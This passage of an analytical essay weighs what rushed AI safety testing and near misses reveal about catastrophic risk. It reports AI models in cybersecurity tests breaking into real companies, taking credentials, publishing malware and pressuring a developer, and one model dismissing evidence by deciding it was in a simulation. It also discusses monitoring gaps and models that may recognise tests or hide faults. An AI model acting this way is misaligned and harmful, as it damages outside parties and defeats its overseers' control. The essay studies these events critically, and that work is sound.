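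Nobody has measured how fast the risk is changing, but capabilities are growing faster than before. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Risk need not rise with benchmark scores, and it could even fall if safeguards improve faster than capabilities do. Experts now need much longer to defeat some companies' defences against biological misuse. But a sceptic who expects the clean record to continue has to argue that risk won't rise with capabilities, because the record can't show that.

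Governments can't simply wait for better data either. Bengio and colleagues called this the "evidence dilemma" because acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Near misses and lucky decisions

A near miss is an event that could have led to severe harm but did not. Catastrophes are rare, so near misses may be the best available evidence of how often a system comes close to one. But people often take near misses as a sign of safety.

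Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley demonstrated this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft who, short of time, had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. One group read that the mission went smoothly, another that the flaw caused trouble but a lucky alignment with the sun saved the mission, and a third that the spacecraft was lost. Participants thought about as well of the manager after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and less well after the loss, although the manager's decisions were the same each time.

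In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive despite a likely dust storm that could wreck it. Some learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged, and about 75% of them chose to drive, compared with about 13% of the others. Both groups had the same information about the chance of damage, so the rover's earlier survival gave the first group no good reason to take the risk.

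Nobody knows the true odds with AI, so people do learn something from surviving a near miss. A company whose models escape their test environment 50 times without hurting anyone has learned that most escapes are harmless, but also that its models can escape. Dillon and Tinsley's participants tended to overlook that kind of bad news.

In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became complacent if they thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions if they thought of it as a disaster that almost happened.

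Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had found a related mistake in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). Across five experiments, students judged other people's decisions after learning the outcomes. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that carried an 8% risk of death. Students thought better of the decision if the patient lived than if the patient died, even though the doctor had known the same things in both cases. The students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect such judgements, but they let outcomes affect theirs.

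The absence of a catastrophe therefore doesn't make OpenAI's decision to test GPT-4o for catastrophic dangers in a single week any better. By the same reasoning, if a model caused a disaster after six months of excellent testing, the disaster alone wouldn't prove that the company had been careless.

### Eight break-ins at three companies

In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, other companies disclosed break-ins of their own. Anthropic has published the most detail. It searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations over six runs, or about one run in 23,500 (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

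In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations before it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

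On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth break-in, which had happened in January and which the company's first search had missed. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* says that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outsider's machine, viewed one person's private information and changed some settings. The model had tried eight times to abandon its task, but the test gave it no way to do so. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

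On 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, Google confirmed three break-ins by Gemini that had happened in May and that it had known about since July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case, used publicly available login details in the other two, and stopped once it identified the companies as real. The model reportedly took no information from the systems, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Google said that there was no damage and that the model had not been acting against instructions, since it had mistaken the systems for part of the test. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, criticised Google for disclosing the break-ins late and dismissing a more serious explanation too quickly, according to RMF24's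 *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*.

Meta disclosed a single break-in in early August. Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness in an outside service, which Meta didn't name, and that the company promised a full account later. Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* reports that sources told The Information the model had also altered the other company's internal environment. If so, Meta's model may have done more damage than Google's, but nobody has published how much.

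All eight break-ins happened in tests built or run by the same outside company, Irregular, which had left internet access open by mistake, so they are closer to one organisational failure than to eight. They are more informative about the models, because several models reached real systems and did not all respond the same way.

### Precursors or contained failures?

People who see the break-ins as signs of worse to come can point out that nobody stopped the models at the time. The January incident went unnoticed until August. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, blamed companies for moving "so fast that they are not taking the time to do things well". David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who campaigns against building superhuman AI, said that companies "can't even contain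 their systems". Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) had taken a similar view of the first disclosure in July.

Mythos 5's reasoning is the most worrying detail. It wrote early on that publishing its software on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, and it never reconsidered. A more capable model that explained away evidence in the same way could do much more harm before anyone noticed.

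The UK AI Security Institute found similar behaviour when it reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. It counted 19 actions that clearly went beyond the tests' limits, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026). In one case, an Anthropic model created online profiles and used them to press a software developer to accept malicious code. The developer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but in that case avoiding harm depended on one person's judgement.

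There is also a good case for the calmer reading. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access and then asked them to break into something, so the models had some reason to treat the real systems as part of the exercise. They used basic techniques and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models. The company says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. Andrew Soltan, a researcher at Oxford, told Xinhua that this "isn't a case of AI going rogue on its own". In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argued that the real lesson of the Hugging Face intrusion was that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong remedies.

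People can also reject talk of rogue AI and still worry about the technology. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* found little evidence that the agents had acted of their own volition, but pointed out that software doesn't need to be autonomous to do terrible damage.

Anthropic's view became less reassuring over the summer. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the fault lay mostly in how people had set up the tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that by the end of August the company also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A company has little to gain from blaming its own models, so this admission deserves some weight.

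Anthropic has since built a system that alerts staff and blocks models from reaching the internet during tests, and has moved 150 engineers to work mainly on security. It also hired METR to investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Irregular says it has fixed the known problems on its side. It is therefore fair to say that the open internet connection, at least, was found and fixed. But it would be too generous to say that the break-ins were contained, because they ended when the models stopped or finished their runs, and people learned of them weeks or months later.

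How alarming the eight break-ins are depends on how often such events lead to a catastrophe. If one in 100 does, eight of them had about an 8% chance of producing at least one. If one in 10,000 does, the chance was less than 0.1%. Eight harmless outcomes were very likely at either rate, so we can't tell from them which rate is right.

Future behaviour would be better evidence. If the open connection was the main cause, break-ins should become rare now that companies have closed it, but if the cause was mainly the models' reasoning, models will keep finding other ways out. The newest of the three models in Anthropic's July account was the only one to stop when it recognised a real target. That is a hopeful sign, but Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

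### Lesser harms alleged in court

An AI system can do harm without causing a catastrophe. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide, and that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety tests on GPT-4o into a week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more lawsuits followed that November, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to suicides and severe delusions.

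These cases link rushed testing to harm more directly than most news stories do. If the allegations are true, they support the claim that a hurriedly tested chatbot can badly hurt vulnerable users. That claim needs different evidence from the one about catastrophe. The tests that OpenAI fitted into that week covered dangers such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. Even perfect tests of that kind would not have shown how the model would respond to a distressed teenager over several months.

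The sceptics' argument is also much weaker against this claim. Everyone would notice a pandemic or a failed power grid, but individual deaths can go uncounted for years. If a chatbot with a billion users seriously harmed one in a million, there would be 1,000 victims without a single catastrophic event. Lawsuits can't establish that rate, because people in distress may turn to chatbots more often than others, and some would have come to harm anyway. To estimate it, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use chatbots.

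## What weak testing says about the level of risk

Someone who complains about a hurried week of tests has usually seen the schedule but no sign of a coming disaster. If the complaint contains no information about the model except how the company tested it, it can't be better evidence of danger than the rushed testing itself, however many sources or documents back it up.

### Deriving the cap

Suppose, using invented figures, that companies rush their tests in 90% of cases where the danger is high and in 60% of cases where it is low. The second figure is large because competition pushes all companies to hurry. Learning for certain that a company rushed then multiplies the odds of high danger by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If a reader first put the chance of high danger at 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which is a chance of about 14%.

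An actual report leaves some doubt about whether the company rushed. Say it has an 80% chance of appearing if the company did and a 20% chance if it didn't. There are two ways for a report to appear, a true one about a company that rushed and a false one about a company that didn't, so their chances have to be added:

chance of a report if danger is high = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

chance of a report if danger is low = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

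The report is four times as likely if the company rushed as if it did not, but its likelihood ratio for danger is only 0.74/0.56, or about 1.32, so it raises the estimate of danger from 10% to about 13%.

More generally, let h be the share of companies that rush where danger is high, l the share that rush where it is low, and k the number of times likelier a report is if the company rushed. Dividing both sums by the chance of a false report gives:

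likelihood ratio = (hk + 1 − h) / (lk + 1 − l)

If k is 1, the report provides no evidence and the ratio is 1. As k grows, the terms without k become negligible and the ratio approaches its cap, h/l. Better journalism can raise k, but it can't change h or l.

The table keeps h at 90% and k at 4, and starts from a 10% estimate of high danger.

| Companies that rush where danger is low | Cap on the ratio | Estimate after one report | Estimate after proof of rushing |
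|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 | 11% | 11% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 13% | 14% |
| 30% | 3 | 18% | 25% |
| 10% | 9 | 24% | 50% |

Many critics say that the whole industry rushes its tests, which makes it hard for them to reject the 60% by arguing that companies with harmless models seldom hurry. If companies rush half of all launches, learning that a particular launch was rushed can at most double the estimated probability that it is dangerous, even if every dangerous launch was rushed. In general, the estimate can grow by at most a factor of one divided by the share of launches that companies rush.

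A better objection from critics is that a report can be evidence of danger apart from what it shows about testing. Testers may complain more readily when the results have frightened them, and some say what they found. The Axios sources who said models were hard to contain were describing the models themselves, so the cap doesn't apply to that part of their account. One way to sort such reports is to set aside everything about dates, staffing and deadlines and check whether any statement about the model remains. In the first reports about GPT-4o in 2024, very little did.

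Rushing can greatly increase the danger even when the cap is low. Suppose 5% of models have a severe hazard, and that careful testing catches and fixes 80% of these hazards while rushed testing catches only 20%. A carefully tested model then has a 1% chance of reaching the public with a severe hazard, and a rushed one has a 4% chance. If companies rush 60% of launches, a reader who knows nothing about a particular launch should estimate its risk at 2.8%. Learning that the company rushed it raises the estimate only to 4%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, although rushing made the launch four times as dangerous. The increase is small because the original estimate already accounted for how common rushing is. The company could still cut the risk by three quarters by testing carefully.

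### What else has to go wrong

A missed hazard does no harm if the model isn't capable enough. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from Anthropic's biology exercises, in which teams of experts work with a model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Claude Mythos 5.2 (released in November 2026) would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model saved experts a lot of time, but its poor judgement still limited what they could achieve with it.

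Safeguards after release can also stop a hazard from doing damage. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints Dario Amodei's reply to critics, in which he said Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. He admitted that the filters also block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors use this to win customers. But the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous material. Anthropic retroactively judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be higher.

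Monitoring may catch trouble that the filters let through. In its August risk report, Anthropic distinguishes between measures that block an action and monitoring that reviews it later, and between reversible and irreversible threats. A review the next morning can be enough if staff can undo the damage, but it is much less useful if a model has already published dangerous information.

A company can also release a model to a few users before everyone else. According to Amodei, Anthropic had Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at hacking, in February 2026. It offered them only to a limited set of cyberdefence partners until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He said the delay let many companies secure their systems first and probably lost Anthropic much of its lead of several months. He was defending his own company, but outsiders can check the dates, and a delay that long was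 probably more than a gesture.

These protections matter most after release. They do little during hacking tests, which companies usually run with safeguards off, as Anthropic did in the 2026 break-ins.

The protections may also fail together. Suppose a missed hazard causes severe harm only if four protections all fail, and each fails 20% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Suppose instead that one company in ten is careless about everything, so each of its protections fails 80% of the time, while each protection at the other nine fails about 13% of the time. The average for each protection is still 20%, but the chance that all four fail is about 4.1%, roughly 26 times as high, almost entirely because of the careless company.

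This is the strongest argument for treating rushed tests as evidence of danger. A report that is four times as likely at the careless company raises the chance that a reader is looking at that company from 10% to 31%, and the chance that all four protections fail from about 4% to about 13%. The risk triples because, in this example, careless companies are rare and hurrying at one stage is correlated with carelessness at all the others. A critic would need evidence of that correlation, such as a company that rushed its tests and also left its monitors off. OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face intrusion is the closest documented example. A company that rushes its tests but releases the model slowly to a few partners may be running very little risk.

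### A low risk that Anthropic could not demonstrate

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions as "low", up from "very low" in its previous risk report. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, agreed in October that the risk was low. Unlike Anthropic, they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, more than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

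METR found both weak assurance and low risk at Anthropic. An employee who had told a reporter in July that the company's checks were inadequate would have had a good case. But a reader who concluded from this that Anthropic's models were likely to cause a catastrophe would have been wrong, by METR's best guess.

Anthropic's own argument doesn't depend on any single test. It gives four reasons to think its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden faults that affect their behaviour everywhere. Its experience with earlier models makes such faults "unlikely", as do its tests of the current models' behaviour. Its experiments with training deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour make them "somewhat unlikely", as does its review of how it trained the current models.

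Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if they don't share a weakness. Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models presumably depends on tests much like the ones it uses now. If those tests can't detect a well-hidden fault, the first and last reasons fail together. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, listing as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities than it has found.

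METR had raised similar doubts before. In March, METR (2026) questioned some of the reasoning in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and how sensitive Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour were. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated AI research. These doubts concerned the arguments for a risk rating, and a rating can be right even when the arguments for it are poor.

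Anthropic's ratings of the risk from its models have risen slowly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the models deployed as of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the rating was "low", although Anthropic thought the evidence could still support "very low", and it was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. thezvi tentatively agreed with the November rating but complained that such decisions come down to "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data without saying in advance which results would change its mind.

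Models that are safe only because their capabilities are limited will stop being safe once those limits are gone. In November METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks increase. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that models' capabilities, and their tendencies to misuse them, might change suddenly as the models grow. A verdict of low risk in July 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the risk in July 2027. If METR is right that the risk is low because capabilities are limited, better safeguards will have to take the place of those limits before then.

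### Danger and ignorance of danger

A test showing that a model can help novices make a weapon is evidence of danger, but if nobody ran the test, nobody knows whether the model can do it.

People who argue about AI risk may mean different things by "risk". Ziosi and colleagues point out that one international safety standard defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people, while a more general standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A company that hasn't tested its model properly already has a risk problem in the general sense, but it may not have one in the safety sense, because the model could be harmless even though the company hasn't proved it.

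A report that safety tests were rushed should raise the risk estimate of anyone who had relied on those tests. Suppose a reader thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before any testing, and believes the tests would catch 80% of dangerous models and raise no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the estimate to about 2%. If the reader learns that the tests were hurried and would have caught only 20% of dangerous models, the same result lowers it only to about 8%. The report roughly quadruples the estimate without adding any facts about the model, because it removes reassurance that the tests never justified. It can't raise the estimate above the original 10%.

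This also explains why the same news story can reasonably alarm one person and not another. Someone who believed OpenAI's assurances about GPT-4o had more reason to raise their estimate of the risk than someone who had always assumed the company hurried.

Testing can be rushed even when the risk is low. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass its tests, and a team that expects a pass may see less reason to insist on another two weeks. But if a company refuses to run a test because it fears the result, the missing test would be evidence of danger. Reporters could help readers distinguish these cases by asking what the testers expected to find.

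Uncertainty about a model's risk is a good reason to test it. Suppose two models each have about a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, as far as anyone can tell. Thorough tests have established the 2% for the first. Nobody has tested the second, which has a 90% chance of being nearly safe, with a risk of 0.1%, and a 10% chance of being very dangerous, with a risk of about 19%. More tests of the first model would achieve nothing. But a test that could tell which kind of model the second one is would let the company hold it back if it were dangerous, cutting the overall risk from about 2% to less than 0.1%. So it can be right to demand better testing even if the model turns out to be harmless, because the test is useful for finding that out.

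Longer testing can resolve uncertainty about a model's risks only when good tests exist. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems caused by experts not having agreed on a method from those caused by companies not carrying out accepted methods. A team that skips its planned biology tests has the second kind of problem and could fix it with another week. If nobody knows how to detect a model that hides its intentions, that is the first kind. Even existing tests can be fragile. According to Ryan, Anthropic has warned that results can change with something as minor as how the answer options are arranged.

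### Habits formed while the stakes are low

Rushed testing may still matter a great deal when the model poses little risk, because it shapes a company's habits. Staff who learn to finish testing in a week when models are weak may keep doing so as models become more capable. Rosie Campbell made this point when she testified that the Bing release in India posed no huge risk but set a bad precedent.

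The best-known account of how this happens is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets had let hot gas escape. Engineers had seen damage to such rings after earlier flights, although the design didn't allow for any. Each time, they analysed the damage, decided that the joint was still safe enough and carried on. As the shuttle kept coming back, they came to expect damage that would once have alarmed them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

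She argued that the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures, but that their idea of an acceptable risk shifted a little with every flight. Her account is often misread as a story about managers who broke the rules to keep to a schedule. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting because of the cold. Their managers overruled them after NASA challenged the evidence.

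An AI company could drift in the same way without anyone deciding to be reckless. If a week of testing is followed by an uneventful launch, a week starts to look like enough. Standards could also slip if a company judges each new model against the last one it released. OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 may suggest that it does this.

But Vaughan studied Challenger because it exploded, and an organisation that tolerates the same sort of deviation for 30 years without an accident is unlikely to have a book written about it. If, to invent some figures, 95% of organisations that suffer a disaster had normalised deviations beforehand, but so had 80% of those that never suffer one, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. Vaughan carefully reconstructed how each decision looked at the time, which protects her from judging the engineers by the outcome but can't show how often such decisions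 end badly.

NASA's engineers had made a related mistake. The presidential commission on the accident found that they had looked for a link between cold and damage only among the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. Adding the undamaged flights made the link obvious. All four flights at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. To learn whether rushed testing leads to disaster, researchers would likewise need to study the launches that didn't end in one.

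The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 makes Vaughan's explanation more convincing. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had again come to treat the strikes as tolerable. The two cases come from the same agency, so they aren't independent, but the second shows that such a habit can survive even a famous disaster.

There is some evidence that weak testing persists at AI companies too. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models could break into real systems, and the company was still running hacking tests without the monitors it used elsewhere. It changed its behaviour after the intrusion, and on 18 August it said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The weak testing lasted until an accident exposed it, which may be tolerable if the first serious accident is small.

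### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson doubts that companies can keep relying on small accidents. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 and reported by The Indian Express. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches.

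Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems gradually and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. He argued that this approach would fail with AI systems that act on their own. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he cited the Hugging Face intrusion and asked readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs, lock up hospitals and never sleep.

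He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before companies build much more capable systems. In an interview quoted by thezvi, he said "we don't know how" to make AI follow human intentions.

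Robinson's essay is better evidence about testing practice than most anonymous reports, because readers know his name and his job. He was also well placed to see whether successive launches followed the same pattern. But he claims less about danger than his tone suggests. He wrote that the need for this much care was new, because current systems were far more capable and dangerous than those of six months before. His account therefore implies that rushing in 2024 and 2025 was less dangerous than the same rushing would be now.

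OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had recently done both, so its actions supported the second claim. But Robinson was complaining about the routine between emergencies, and a company can pause for a crisis and then go back to rushing from one launch to the next.

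OpenAI has long argued that AI should be released gradually, so that people and institutions have time to adapt and companies can learn from real use what they can't learn in a laboratory. The discovery model supports the second point, since hundreds of millions of users put far more effort into a model than any team of testers. Users spotted the flattery in GPT-4o within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called gradual release "a massive success". He argued that if it is now too dangerous to make models much more powerful, companies will have learned that from releasing the earlier ones.

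Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted helping to spread the idea. He still thought companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way. He objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about, which speeds up the launch without teaching anyone anything. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, said Robinson was right that professional safety engineering was not well enough established in AI, and that the practices of a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

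Robinson's comparison with aviation is an odd one for an industry that must stop learning by making mistakes, because aviation became safe partly by investigating crashes. Engineers also understand how wings and reactors fail far better than anyone understands how AI models do. Redundant protections could stop a careless employee from leaving a test connected to the internet, but nobody can be sure how many layers would contain a model that is trying to get past them. Robinson's call for new science addresses this problem, but that science would take much longer than a few extra weeks of testing.

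Trial and error is a reasonable way to learn when errors are small, quickly noticed and reversible. It worked for a chatbot that flattered its users, but it would be a terrible way to learn whether a model can help somebody start a pandemic. For the cases in between, Brundage's distinction suggests a practical check, which is that a company could publish, for each launch, the faults it already knew about and what it expected to learn by releasing the model anyway.
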